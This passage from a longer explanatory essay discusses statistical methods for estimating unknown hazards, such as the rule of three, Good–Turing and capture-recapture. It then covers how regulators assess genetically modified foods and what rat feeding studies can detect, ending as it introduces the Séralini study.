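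*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) reviews exercises in which several teams separately assessed the same industrial plant. The teams had the same source data but could choose their own methods. Their estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public commonly differed more than a thousandfold, and in some cases a millionfold. These differences don't measure how many hazards the teams missed, because two teams could list the same scenarios and still disagree about the probabilities. But when two estimates differed this much, at least one was badly wrong, and no team could have discovered this from its own report.

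Rae and colleagues conclude that such assessments are too inaccurate to be trusted for the total risk. They still think that analysts who do them well probably help people design safer systems, and they suggest that several analyses by people with different backgrounds might be a cheap way to learn more about a plant. Two lists may also help estimate what both missed, and other statistical methods need only one set of records.

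### Trials in which nothing went wrong

Suppose that 300 people eat a new food and it harms none of them. Let p be the chance that it harms any one person. If each person's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no harm among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we can ask which p would make such a clean trial a 5% fluke:

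(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. With 300 people, p is about 1%, so if the true rate were higher than 1%, the chance of seeing at least one case would have been above 95%.

The rule is useful here because the 1% limit covers all harms taken together, including those on nobody's list, as long as they would have appeared during the trial and somebody would have recognised them. It therefore does not cover diseases that develop slowly. People also fall ill for other reasons, so researchers usually have to show that those who ate the food were ill no more often than a comparison group, which takes more people than the simple rule requires. The volunteers must also resemble the people who will eventually eat the food. If they were all healthy adults, the limit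 does not apply to infants.

Even when all of this holds, the limit may be too high to be reassuring. If 300 million people eat a staple food, a harm that affects 1% of them affects three million people. To lower the limit to one in a million, researchers would have to follow about three million people and find no cases.

By the same calculation, NASA could conclude little from its first 24 flights. Three divided by 24 is one in eight, so the record before the *Challenger* launch was compatible with a risk even higher than the 1 in 12 that analysts later calculated. Rae and colleagues make a similar point about plants that analysts expect to have one accident in a million years. Forty years without an accident is negligible evidence that the analysts were right, because by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as about one accident in 13 years.

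### Causes that have turned up only once

When many incidents have been recorded, it is possible to estimate the chance that the next one will have a cause nobody has seen before. The British statistician I. J. Good published a way to do this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a plant has recorded 200 incidents and 12 of them had causes that appear nowhere else in the record, the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%.

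To see why this works, we can set aside each of the 200 incidents in turn and check whether its cause appears among the other 199. The cause will be missing for exactly those 12 incidents. Each would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199, so about 6% of incidents have been surprises.

This estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture of causes as past ones. A plant changes that mixture when it fixes a problem or installs new equipment. The estimate also depends on how finely investigators sort the causes. It will be close to zero if they file everything under "human error" or "equipment failure", because hardly any cause will appear only once, and it will be 100% if they describe each incident in so much detail that every cause is unique.

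The 6% is the chance that an incident, if one occurs, will have a new cause. It doesn't measure how likely an incident is or how many causes remain undiscovered. The method also can't produce an estimate for a new food with no recorded cases of harm, because it works by dividing counts of recorded cases.

### Two teams with one plant

The third method comes from ecology. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, and then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. The equivalent for hazards is to have two teams search the same plant separately.

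Suppose that the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 40, or half of them. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 hazards are half of the total, which must then be 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain to be found.

To make the calculation, someone has to decide which entries on the two lists are the same hazard, which is harder than recognising a mark on a fish. If one team writes "wrong dose" and the other writes "pharmacist misreads prescription", it is not obvious whether they have found one hazard or two. In the example above, a generous judge who matched 24 pairs would estimate that 4 hazards remained unfound, while a strict judge who matched 16 would estimate 21. Hospital researchers have had to compare lists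 of this kind. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, applied two methods to one clinic for patients on blood thinners, and Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams analyse how a hospital used the same two antibiotics.

The teams must also search independently. If one looks mainly at chemistry and the other at growing conditions, they will find few of the same hazards and the estimate will be too high. With only 5 hazards in common, it would be 240. An estimate that is too low is more worrying. This can happen because experts in a field have often studied the same textbooks and past accidents, so they tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones.

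If the plant had the 60 hazards in the estimate and another 100 that neither team's methods could find, the teams would still find 40 and 30, with 20 in common. They would still conclude that only 10 were left, when the true number was 110. The two lists would not reveal the mistake, because the calculation uses only hazards that at least one team found. The method can therefore estimate how many hazards the teams missed by chance, but not how many neither team could have found.

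A third team with a different background might help if its methods can find some of the 100. But there may be further hazards that none of the three teams can find.

### A number for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli, who wanted to add a branch for unknown causes to every fault tree, also worked out how to give that branch a number. Their method starts from the total. Engineers usually have some idea of how often a type of system fails, whatever the cause. For example, launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so it would be surprising if a new one failed less than once in 500. If P_T is the total probability of failure and P_K is the probability of failure from known causes, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

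P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

The division corrects for cases in which a known and an unknown cause would both have made the system fail, and it assumes the two kinds of cause are independent. Suppose known causes give a 10% chance of failure, and the total chance, judged from similar systems, is 30%. The chance of failure from unknown causes is then 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Everett and Dezfuli used ranges instead of single numbers, with averages of 10% and 30%, and got an average of 23%.

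An advantage of this method is that successful operation can lower the estimated risk from unknown causes. In a standard risk assessment, a hundred flights without an accident hardly change the result, because analysts calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If the assessment includes a branch for unknown causes, each safe flight slightly lowers the estimated probability that a common but undiscovered fault exists.

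Everett and Dezfuli, however, rely on the beliefs of experts for the total. They do not think this requires much, since someone with no view about the total would have no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This argument seems weak, because a person can know that new systems usually bring surprises without being able to say whether the total for this one is 3% or 30%. Experts can also be much too sure of such figures. Slovic and colleagues mention a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

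To choose the total for a GM crop, analysts face Knight's problem of deciding which cases count as similar. If they take the total from other new crop varieties, the branch for unknown causes will get a tiny probability, but they cannot use the formula to check whether those varieties are the right cases.

### Why rare and severe hazards are different

All four methods estimate how many hazards there are or how often harm occurs, but not how severe the harm will be. If two teams have missed ten hazards, all ten may cause only a stomach ache, or one may be fatal.

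A hazard too rare to affect these estimates can do more damage than all the others combined. Suppose a group of plants has had 200 incidents in 1,000 plant-years, each doing about the same damage, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident has a new cause is 6%. Suppose the plants also have a hidden fault that leads to an accident once in 10,000 plant-years. There is about a 90% chance that the record contains no such accident. The fault would account for only one incident in about 2,000, so the estimate would be around 6% whether or not the fault existed. But if the accident did 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary incident, the fault would in the long run cause about five times as much damage as all the ordinary incidents combined.

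Analysts can reduce this problem by pooling records from many industrial plants, as Benjamin and colleagues did with reactors, but then they have to assume that the plants are similar. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often a harm occurs. This limit holds even for rare harms, but after a trial of ordinary size it is far too high to rule them out. Any limit on severity has to come from other knowledge, such as how much of a toxin a crop could produce.

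### What nuclear regulators do about it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this completeness uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty from contributions to risk that an assessment leaves out. Its handbook, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), distinguishes this from uncertainty about the numbers that go into the model and about whether the model is built correctly. It then divides completeness uncertainty into a known part and an unknown part.

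The known part is the hazards that analysts are aware of but have not modelled. For instance, a plant's risk assessment may leave out earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. The operator can extend the assessment to cover them or do a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If the operator assumed that every earthquake above a certain strength would melt the core, and the estimated total risk still hardly changed, leaving earthquakes out would not affect the decision.

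Nobody can make pessimistic assumptions about a failure that nobody has imagined, so Drouin and colleagues leave the unknown part to other means, such as safety margins, and to monitoring a plant and correcting problems as they appear. They do not try to quantify the unknown part.

The line between known and unknown incompleteness is blurred. Drouin and colleagues' examples of known incompleteness include failure mechanisms that analysts omitted because nobody had recognised that they might exist, which seem to belong with the unknown. These mechanisms appear in the same entry as the effects of ageing and plant organisation, which engineers know about but do not agree on how to model. The South Texas control rods show why the two kinds are hard to separate. Engineers knew that fuel assemblies change with use, but nobody had asked whether the change could stop a rod near the bottom of its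 fall.

### Complete enough for the decision

A regulator may not need a complete list of hazards, as long as it knows whether the missing part could change its decision. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, define comprehensiveness this way. They calculate a lower and an upper bound on the risk and compare both with the legal limit. If both bounds are below the limit, the facility is safe, and if both are above it, the facility is unsafe. In either case the scenarios are comprehensive enough. If the limit lies between the bounds, the analysts have more work to do. The paper calls the gap between the bounds the residual uncertainty.

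*Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (Tosoni and Zio, 2019) applies the idea to a near-surface repository in Belgium to illustrate the method. It describes the site with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how different factors affect one another and, eventually, the radiation dose to the public. Where experts disagreed about a probability, or there were too few computer simulations to settle it, Tosoni and Zio kept the whole range of plausible values. The chance of exceeding the dose limit came out at between 0.03% and 99%. A better choice of simulations narrowed this to between 3.3% and 86%, which is still too wide to base a decision on, so in the terms of Tosoni and colleagues the scenarios may not have been comprehensive.

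This definition is sensible, and it replaces an unanswerable question with one that people can sometimes answer. But the bounds cover only the factors in the network. If the analysts left out an important process because they had never thought of it, the bounds would not get any wider, and the risk could look safely below the limit when it was not. A narrow range can therefore result from omissions as well as from good knowledge.

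To cover unlisted hazards as well, the upper bound has to come from a method that would register any harm, whatever its cause, such as the rule of three. If 300 people eat a new food with no ill effects, the rule gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 100 on the rate of harms that would appear during the trial. That is enough for a regulator concerned only with such harms and willing to accept a rate of one in 50, even though its list of hazards is no more complete than before. A regulator that would accept only one in a million would learn almost nothing from the trial.

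## How do regulators look for unexpected harm in a GM food?

Regulators ask how a GM crop differs from a conventional variety that people already eat, called the comparator, and then test the differences. This method is called comparative assessment. Regulators do not try to list everything in the crop that might hurt someone, and they cannot follow three million people before they approve it.

Regulators work this way partly because ordinary food would fail the safety tests used for chemicals. To set a limit for a pesticide residue, toxicologists feed animals doses far above what people would get, find the highest dose that seems to do no harm, and usually allow people a hundredth of it. Even if rats stayed healthy on nothing but potatoes, this hundredfold margin would limit potatoes to 1% of a person's diet. The international food standards body Codex Alimentarius noted in its *Guideline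 for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment of Foods* (2003) that many foods contain substances that would probably look harmful in conventional safety tests.

Comparing a GM plant with its parent lets the regulator ignore whatever the two share. Potatoes, for example, naturally contain a poison called solanine. If a GM potato contains the same amount as its parent, people who switch to it are no worse off in that respect, and nobody has to work out how dangerous solanine is. In the earlier example of a food with 1,000 substances, the regulator could set aside all 166 million groups of three, as long as the old food contains them in the same amounts. But a GM crop can pass even if it is as unhealthy as the plant it is compared with. The regulator also has to find the differences, and nobody can list every way two plants might differ.

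### From US policy to an international guideline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published an early version of the method in May 1992. Its *Statement of Policy* told developers to compare a new variety with its parent and to check for known toxins, allergens moved from one food to another, changes in important nutrients, and new or altered proteins, carbohydrates and fats. The FDA admitted that nobody could draw up a complete list of toxins for any plant species, and that its guidance "should not be viewed as exhaustive". It told developers to concentrate on toxins that had already harmed people or animals, or had reached unsafe levels in the same species or a relative.

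The FDA based its case for such a short list mostly on history. Plants carry disused chemical pathways, and a genetic change could in principle switch one back on and produce a toxin that nobody associates with the species. But the changes that could do this also happen during ordinary growth and breeding. In the few cases where a commercial variety reached unsafe toxin levels, one of the parent species was already known for that toxin. In the 1970s, for example, breeders crossed a potato with an inedible wild one and got a variety with too much solanine. This history is fairly good evidence about poisons that make people ill quickly, but much weaker evidence about those that act slowly.

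A year later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, gave the method its early name, "substantial equivalence". The main conclusion of *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* (1993) was that if a new food is substantially equivalent to an existing one, it "can be treated in the same manner with respect to safety". One example was a potato with an added gene for the coat protein of a potato virus. People have long eaten this protein in infected potatoes, so the GM potato would count as equivalent if it had roughly as much of the protein as an infected one and the engineering had not upset its natural toxins or starch.

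The OECD did not say how similar two foods had to be to count as substantially equivalent. Its reasoning was also nearly circular, because a new food qualified only after somebody had concluded, with "reasonable certainty", that it would do no harm compared with the old one. A case study in the same report, by the FDA's Eric Flamm, shows how flexible the term was. Cheesemakers traditionally got chymosin, an enzyme that curdles milk, from calves' stomachs, and engineered bacteria later provided a new source. The enzyme was identical, but the impurities were completely different. The FDA reviewed the impurities and found that they did not affect safety, and on that basis Flamm called the two preparations substantially equivalent in safety and function. He added that there were no agreed criteria for equivalence between enzyme preparations, so the term could cover all food-processing enzymes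 or only those that do the same job and come from the same microbe.

Codex Alimentarius partly clarified the role of substantial equivalence in 2003. Under its guidelines, substantial equivalence is only a starting point for finding differences and is "not a safety assessment in itself". The assessment ends with a judgement about whether the new food is as safe as the old one, which does not imply that either is absolutely safe. The guidelines matter because World Trade Organization rules recognise them. According to the National Academies' *Regulation of Current and Future Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a country that follows the Codex process for GM food complies with the relevant trade agreement.

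Codex also distinguished two kinds of unintended effect, meaning a change in the plant other than the one its developer intended. Some are predictable from what the new gene does or where it was inserted, and others are unexpected. The guideline states that "no individual test can detect all possible unintended effects" or identify with certainty the ones that matter to health. Developers therefore have to supply several kinds of data, which together should show that harm is unlikely. As with the two teams searching for hazards, this works only if the tests do not all miss the same hazards.

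### From the DNA to the new protein

Suppose a developer has put a bacterial gene into maize. The Codex assessment begins with the history of the maize and the bacterium, including any toxins or allergies associated with either. The developer must then report how many copies of the new DNA the plant contains, where they are, and the sequence of each insertion and the DNA on either side of it. This can reveal an extra copy, a broken maize gene, or a place where new and old DNA together code for a protein that nobody designed. The developer must also show that plants inherit the insertion stably over several generations.

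Sequencing is good at finding changes in the DNA near the insertion, but it does not show how those changes affect the plant. If the insertion breaks a gene whose function nobody knows, the developer may not learn whether the break matters until later tests. The new protein might also disturb the plant's chemistry in ways that do not show up in the DNA.

Next, the developer measures how much of the new protein the plant makes, in which parts, and whether it has the intended structure. A plant cell can modify a protein after making it, for instance by attaching sugars, so the same gene may give a slightly different product in maize than in a bacterium. These measurements can detect such differences. Toxicity tests need large amounts of the protein, and extracting enough from the plant is difficult, so developers often produce it in bacteria. They then have to show that the bacterial version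 matches the plant version, so that the test results apply to the protein people will eat.

To check for toxicity, the developer compares the new protein's sequence with those of known toxins and tests whether heat and simulated digestive juices break it down. If the protein is unlike anything people have safely eaten, the developer may also have to feed it to animals. Because the dose can be high, this conventional toxicity test can reveal a toxic effect that nobody predicted, but it covers only that protein and not other substances that have changed in the plant. A protein's safety can also depend on whether the food is cooked. Kidney beans contain lectins, proteins that cause severe vomiting unless cooking destroys them, so the FDA warned that a lectin would become a hazard if someone moved it into tomatoes, which people eat raw.

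Allergy is harder to assess, since Codex accepted that no definitive test can predict whether people will become allergic to a new protein. The developer first checks whether the gene came from a food or organism that causes allergies. If it did, the developer has to assume that the protein is an allergen unless evidence shows otherwise. The developer then uses a computer to compare the protein's sequence of amino acids, its building blocks, with those of known allergens in a database. A match of more than 35% over a stretch of at least 80 amino acids counts as a warning. Resistance to pepsin, a stomach enzyme, is also a warning, because several food allergens resist it. But some proteins that pepsin breaks down still cause allergies, and the sequence comparison can detect only resemblances to allergens in the database.

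When the source is a known allergen, researchers can also test whether antibodies in blood serum from people with the allergy attach to the new protein. Codex cites an expert group's estimate that eight suitable serum samples are enough for 99% certainty that the protein is not a major allergen, and 24 that it is not a minor one. The reasoning resembles the rule of three. If half of the people with an allergy react to a particular protein, the chance that none of eight reacts is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. If only one in five reacts, the chance that none of 24 does is (4/5)²⁴, or about 0.5%.

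### The soybean with a Brazil-nut protein

A serum test of this kind stopped a GM soybean in the 1990s. Soybeans are low in the nutrient methionine, and the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had given them a gene for 2S albumin, a methionine-rich protein from Brazil nuts. Some people are allergic to Brazil nuts, but nobody had established which protein was mainly responsible.

Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues (1996) reported in *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans* that antibodies from eight of nine people with the allergy attached both to purified 2S albumin and to a protein in the GM soybean. All three people who also had skin-prick tests reacted to Brazil nut and to the GM soybean, but not to ordinary soybean. They concluded that 2S albumin was probably a major Brazil-nut allergen and that genetic engineering could move an allergen from one food to another. A later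 study, *Sensitization to the major allergen of Brazil nut*, supported the first conclusion by finding antibodies to 2S albumin in all 11 of its patients who had suffered severe reactions to Brazil nuts.

According to TIEE, a teaching resource of the Ecological Society of America, Pioneer paid for the research and dropped the soybean because of the results, long before any product reached the market. Supporters of GM food can fairly cite this as an example of the system working. Allergy to something in Brazil nuts was already on the list, and the researchers could find people who had it, so they did not need to suspect 2S albumin in particular.

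They could not have done the same with a protein from an organism that nobody eats, because there would have been no allergic patients to provide serum. The FDA said in 1992 that it knew of no practical way to predict whether a wholly new protein would cause allergies, and in 2003 Codex could still offer only indirect signs. Regulators faced roughly this problem with the Cry9C protein in StarLink maize.

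### Comparing whole plants

The steps so far deal mainly with what the developer added. To find changes elsewhere in the plant, developers grow it next to its comparator, ideally a line that is almost genetically identical apart from the new DNA. They use several sites with different growing conditions and record traits such as height, yield, flowering and disease. Breeders also do much of this for commercial reasons. The FDA estimated that a new variety typically goes through 10 to 100 site-years of trials (the number of sites multiplied by the number of years).

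A field trial is to some extent an untargeted test, because almost any large disturbance to a plant's chemistry may make it grow badly. A developer who finds stunted plants can discard them without knowing what went wrong. But a change may harm the people who eat a plant without harming the plant itself. Many natural toxins protect plants from insects, so a variety with too much of one could grow very well in the field.

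Developers also measure the plant's composition. For each major crop, the OECD publishes a list of the nutrients, natural toxins and other substances worth measuring, such as solanine in potatoes. These measurements can reveal a harmful rise in a known toxin or a loss of vitamins, even if nobody can explain the change. But Codex defines the key toxins as those "known to be inherently present in the plant". If engineering reactivated a disused metabolic pathway and produced a toxin never seen in maize, that toxin would not be on the maize list. Developers can look beyond the list with broad chemical profiling and feeding trials of the whole food.

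Even for the listed substances, the results need interpreting. If researchers test 60 substances and count as significant any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, they should expect about three significant differences between identical plants. The European Union (EU) requires developers to run two statistical tests. The difference test compares the GM plant with its comparator. The equivalence test checks whether the GM plant falls within the range of several conventional varieties grown in the same trial.

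Suppose the comparator contains 10 milligrams of a toxin per kilogram, the GM plant contains 14, and conventional varieties range from 5 to 20. The GM plant may fail the difference test, but it passes the equivalence test. Passing it is reasonable for this toxin, because people already eat varieties that contain more. However, the rise might be a sign that the engineering has disturbed a pathway, and the same disturbance might have increased something that nobody measured.

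Dolezel, Miklau and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Meets Risk*, complain that regulators do not follow up such signs. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM crops for the EU, has so far accepted developers' arguments that the differences fell within natural variation and did not affect food safety. It has not treated any difference as biologically relevant or as a reason for more tests. This may be because developers discard abnormal plants before they apply for approval, in which case the record is reassuring. It may also be because the range of natural variation is so wide that hardly any plant would fall outside it. The record does not show which explanation is right, but some suspicion is reasonable because the check has never led to more tests.

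### What differs between the US and the EU?

Regulators in the United States and Europe follow similar scientific steps, but they differ mainly in who has to be satisfied before a food goes on sale. Under its 1992 policy, the FDA presumes that foods from GM crops are safe unless the details of a case suggest otherwise. Developers assess their own foods and may consult the agency. If the consultation goes well, the FDA sends them a letter saying it has no further questions, which is not an approval. Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics*, reports that the FDA believed all GM varieties marketed by then had gone through this voluntary process, although the public could not easily see the details of the tests.

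There are exceptions. If a new protein is very unlike anything in food, such as a novel sweetener, the developer may need formal approval for it as a food additive. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates the insecticidal proteins in Bt crops as pesticides.

Pelletier points out that the FDA in effect separated expected harms from unexpected ones. Before a crop goes on sale, developers concentrate on the intended new protein and on known nutrients, toxins and allergens. Unexpected effects mostly fall under the law on adulterated food, which allows the FDA to act if there is a "reasonable possibility" that a substance in the food will injure people. The FDA can therefore remove a GM food that turns out to be harmful, but only after somebody discovers the harm. Pelletier thinks this arrangement suited both a government that wanted to interfere as little as possible with the industry and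 scientists who had no good methods of screening for unintended toxins and allergens. Pelletier argues that the claim "there is no evidence of harm" therefore mostly reflects missing evidence, but also says that critics who call GM foods dangerous are mostly describing possible harm that nobody has demonstrated.

In the EU, a developer must have a GM food assessed and authorised before selling it, and the rules specify which comparisons and statistical tests to submit. (A law adopted in 2026 changes this for some gene-edited plants.) Compulsory review makes it harder for a developer to skip a test or interpret an unfavourable result generously. It adds much less protection against a harm that none of the required tests can detect, because regulators would miss it too.

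### The dispute over substantial equivalence

In October 1999, the policy researcher Erik Millstone, with Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer, criticized substantial equivalence in a commentary in *Nature*. They argued that nobody had defined how different a GM food could be and still count as equivalent, and that the concept served as an excuse for not doing toxicological tests. Radford (1999) reported in the *Guardian* that they called the idea "pseudo-scientific" and wanted GM crops to pass toxicity tests like those for new drugs. They also thought there had been too few tests of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean, which might have become toxic because of the new gene combined with the weedkiller farmers would spray on it.

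Several scientists replied in *Nature* the following week. The biologists Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver objected that, by the same argument, every new conventional variety would need testing with every pesticide, plant disease and growing condition. "We would be drowning in toxicity tests," they wrote. Derek Burke, a former chairman of the British committee on novel foods, called the idea about the weedkiller "bizarre" and said that 300 million Americans were eating GM food with no sign of a problem.

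Miller (1999), who had founded the FDA's biotechnology office and served on the OECD's expert group, argued in a separate reply that Millstone and colleagues had misunderstood the term "substantial equivalence". It was only regulatory shorthand for foods that raise no special safety issues, and the OECD had borrowed it from US rules on medical devices that closely resemble older ones. Miller also thought it inconsistent to demand expensive tests of GM plants but not of the dozens of conventional varieties that enter the market each year, some of them bred from species that would never cross in nature.

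Millstone and colleagues were right that "substantial equivalence" had no definition, as Flamm had more or less admitted in a case study six years earlier. Calling the term shorthand does not really answer them, because the OECD had told regulators to treat an equivalent food like the old one "with respect to safety", so regulators needed a threshold for how similar the two foods had to be. EU law at the time even had a simplified procedure for some foods from GM crops, according to Schenkelaars Biotechnology Consultancy's *GM Food Crops and Application of Substantial Equivalence in the European Union* (2001).

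Their claim about toxicology was only partly right. Equivalence had largely replaced toxicity testing of the whole bean, but Monsanto had still tested the new enzyme, feeding it to mice and showing that digestion breaks it down quickly. Drug-style tests would have worked poorly on the whole bean because an animal can't eat a hundred times its normal diet. Trewavas and Leaver showed that the demand would be impractical if applied consistently, but not that comparisons detect every important harm. Burke's 300 million Americans are evidence against common and obvious illnesses, but not against slow or subtle ones.

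The 2003 guideline partly met the critics' objections. Besides demoting equivalence to a starting point, Codex Alimentarius advised that regulators may need to compare the GM plant as farmers would grow it, for example, sprayed with a herbicide. It also told them to consider whether a herbicide-tolerant plant could accumulate residues of the herbicide or toxic products formed from it, which made Burke's "bizarre" idea a routine part of the assessment.

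### Plants without a good comparator

Comparative assessment works best when a crop has one or two new proteins and is otherwise meant to stay the same. Dolezel and colleagues, who work for environment agencies in Austria and Germany, argue that gene editing is making such crops less typical. Researchers have already changed more than 100 genes in a plant at once, and they have designed some plants to differ from their parents in growth, shape and chemistry.

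An older GM soybean shows why unintended changes can be hard to detect. Its developer silenced a gene so that the beans would contain more oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil. The beans differed significantly from their comparator in 51 measurements. Many differences are expected when a plant stops converting one fatty acid into others, but an unintended change could easily be missed among so many intended ones. Codex suggests adding a comparator that is closer in composition, which for this soybean might be another oil rich in oleic acid. That helps to assess the nutritional effects of the oil, but it cannot show whether the engineering disturbed something else in the bean.

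Some plants may have no suitable comparator. EFSA has considered a tomato that scientists would make by editing a wild relative until it resembles a crop. The wild plant is the natural comparator, but people have no history of eating it safely. People have eaten ordinary tomatoes for centuries, but the new plant does not descend from them. EFSA suggested either using several comparators, which it has not yet defined, or assessing the tomato on its own.

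Dolezel and colleagues focus mainly on environmental risks. They accept that comparison is useful for food when there are reference varieties with a history of safe use, and EU food law already allows a stand-alone assessment when there are none. For the environment, they propose starting from specific hypotheses about harm and testing them on whole plants under realistic conditions. This would probably catch more than measuring a standard list of characteristics, but somebody still has to think of the hypotheses. A stand-alone assessment of a food has the same limitation. Without a familiar plant for comparison, the regulator has to list what in the food could be harmful, and nobody can show that the list is complete.

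## What can feeding studies detect, and what have they found?

Feeding the whole food to animals seems to avoid this problem, because nobody has to know in advance what might be harmful. Suppose a GM maize contains a poison that no chemist has described. Rats that eat it may lose weight, develop liver damage or die early. Researchers can detect this by comparing how often rats fall ill on the new maize and on the old one, even if they don't know what the poison is or how it works.

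Researchers also check the animals quite thoroughly. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of the European trials. Staff checked every rat twice a day, weighed the rats regularly, and analysed their blood and urine. After two years, a pathologist examined around forty kinds of tissue under a microscope. These checks could miss only harms that are small, slow, rare or peculiar to humans, which are the harms that critics of GM food mostly worry about.

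### Rats cannot eat a hundred times as much maize

The large doses that toxicologists use for pesticide residues also make up for testing few animals. Suppose a food additive harms one in 10,000 at the dose people get. A trial with 100 rats at that dose would almost certainly find nothing, but at a hundred times the dose the additive might harm a third of them.

Nobody can do this with maize, and even a diet of nothing but maize would make a rat ill for reasons unrelated to genetic engineering. In the European trials, maize made up 33% of the feed, or 50% in one case. For a person who gets 5% of their food from maize, a 33% diet is about seven times the usual share. For someone who lives mainly on maize porridge, there is no margin at all. (Rats do eat several times as much as people for each kilogram of body weight, which raises the dose somewhat.)

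Developers can feed animals high doses of the new protein by itself, but researchers can't do this with an unknown poison because they don't know which substance to extract. An untargeted trial therefore can't use the high doses that make small experiments informative.

An accident in one of the trials shows how a known poison can go unnoticed. In *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety* (Zeljenková, Aláčová and colleagues, 2016), the ordinary, non-GM control maize contained more fumonisins than the other maize. Moulds produce these poisons, which damage the liver and kidneys of rats at high doses. In the first week, the male control rats got about 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the highest dose that had done no visible harm in an earlier study, and the dose fell after that. The control rats showed no sign of liver or kidney damage,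 probably because they had none. The researchers knew about the fumonisins only because chemists had tested the feed specifically for them. If the GM maize had contained an unknown poison at a similarly low dose, nobody would have found it.

### How many rats does it take?

Suppose a food causes a disease that rats never get otherwise, and that it strikes a proportion p of the animals. By the formula behind the rule of three, the chance that a group of n rats includes at least one case is

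1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Proportion of rats harmed | Chance of at least one case among 10 rats | Among 50 rats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Feeding studies commonly use ten animals of each sex per group, as did a company trial of rats that EFSA reviewed in *Assessment of genetically modified maize Bt11 × MIR162 × MIR604 × 1507*. If the maize caused a new disease in one male in twenty, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten males in a group fed the maize would get it.

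These figures are also too optimistic, because rats get most diseases anyway. When control rats have tumours too, researchers have to show that the rate went up, and a single extra tumour can't show that. Steinberg and colleagues calculated the smallest increase they had an 80% chance of detecting with 50 rats of each sex per group. A condition found in 1% of control rats would have to affect 16% of the treated rats, and one found in 10% would have to affect 32%. Doubling the group size would lower these rates only to about 9% and 24%.

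The detection limit is even higher for the most common tumours. In their trial, 44% of the female control rats had mammary tumours. By the same kind of calculation, the rate among the rats fed the test food would have had to reach about 71% before the researchers could expect to detect a difference. If a food raised the human cancer rate by that much, people would probably notice the increase without a feeding study.

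Measurements such as organ weights and liver enzymes are more sensitive than yes-or-no outcomes because every rat contributes a number. With 16 rats per group, housed in eight pairs, Steinberg and colleagues could expect to detect a change of about 30% in most of their measurements. Their study would detect a general shift of that size in how the body works, but not a severe reaction in one rat out of a hundred.

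A longer trial gives slow diseases time to develop, which is the usual argument for feeding rats for two years instead of 90 days. But old rats differ more from one another than young rats do, because they get kidney disease and tumours whatever they eat. Steinberg and colleagues found that most measurements varied more after one or two years than after three or six months, so an effect had to be larger for them to detect it later in the trial.

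### Differences that arise by chance

Like chemical comparisons of plants, feeding trials turn up some significant differences even when the food is harmless. In the one-year trial with the mouldy control maize, Zeljenková and colleagues made 609 comparisons between groups. With the usual 5% threshold, they should have expected about 30 significant differences by chance, and they found 21. (A third of the comparisons were between two non-GM varieties.)

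Other standard statistical tests on the same data gave 11, 12 or 39 significant differences. Someone could have chosen the test that gave 39 to raise an alarm, or the one that gave 11 to avoid it. This is a good reason to make researchers name their test before they see the data.

To separate real effects from chance ones, toxicologists ask whether rats that ate more of the food were affected more, whether related measurements changed too, and whether the tissue looked abnormal. If a food damages the kidneys, for instance, the levels of several substances in the blood should change together. Toxicologists often also ask whether males and females reacted the same way.

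These checks are sensible, but they rely on knowing what patterns harm usually follows. A substance that acts like a hormone may affect only one sex, or may have a larger effect at a low dose than at a high one. Researchers can collect the data without a hypothesis, but they need some idea of what harm looks like to interpret it, and they may mistake an unfamiliar kind of harm for chance. The best way to tell harm from chance is to repeat the measurement in new animals.

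### The Séralini study

The most famous feeding trial of a GM crop had both problems, small groups and many comparisons. In September 2012, the French molecular biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a two-year study of NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup. They used 200 Sprague–Dawley rats in groups of ten, with one control group and nine treated groups for each sex. Three treated groups ate feed containing 11%, 22% or 33% NK603, three ate feed containing the same percentages of NK603 sprayed with Roundup in the field, and three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup.

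They reported that treated females died two to three times as often as the controls and developed more large mammary tumours. Treated males had more liver and kidney damage. Newspapers around the world printed photographs of rats with enormous tumours.

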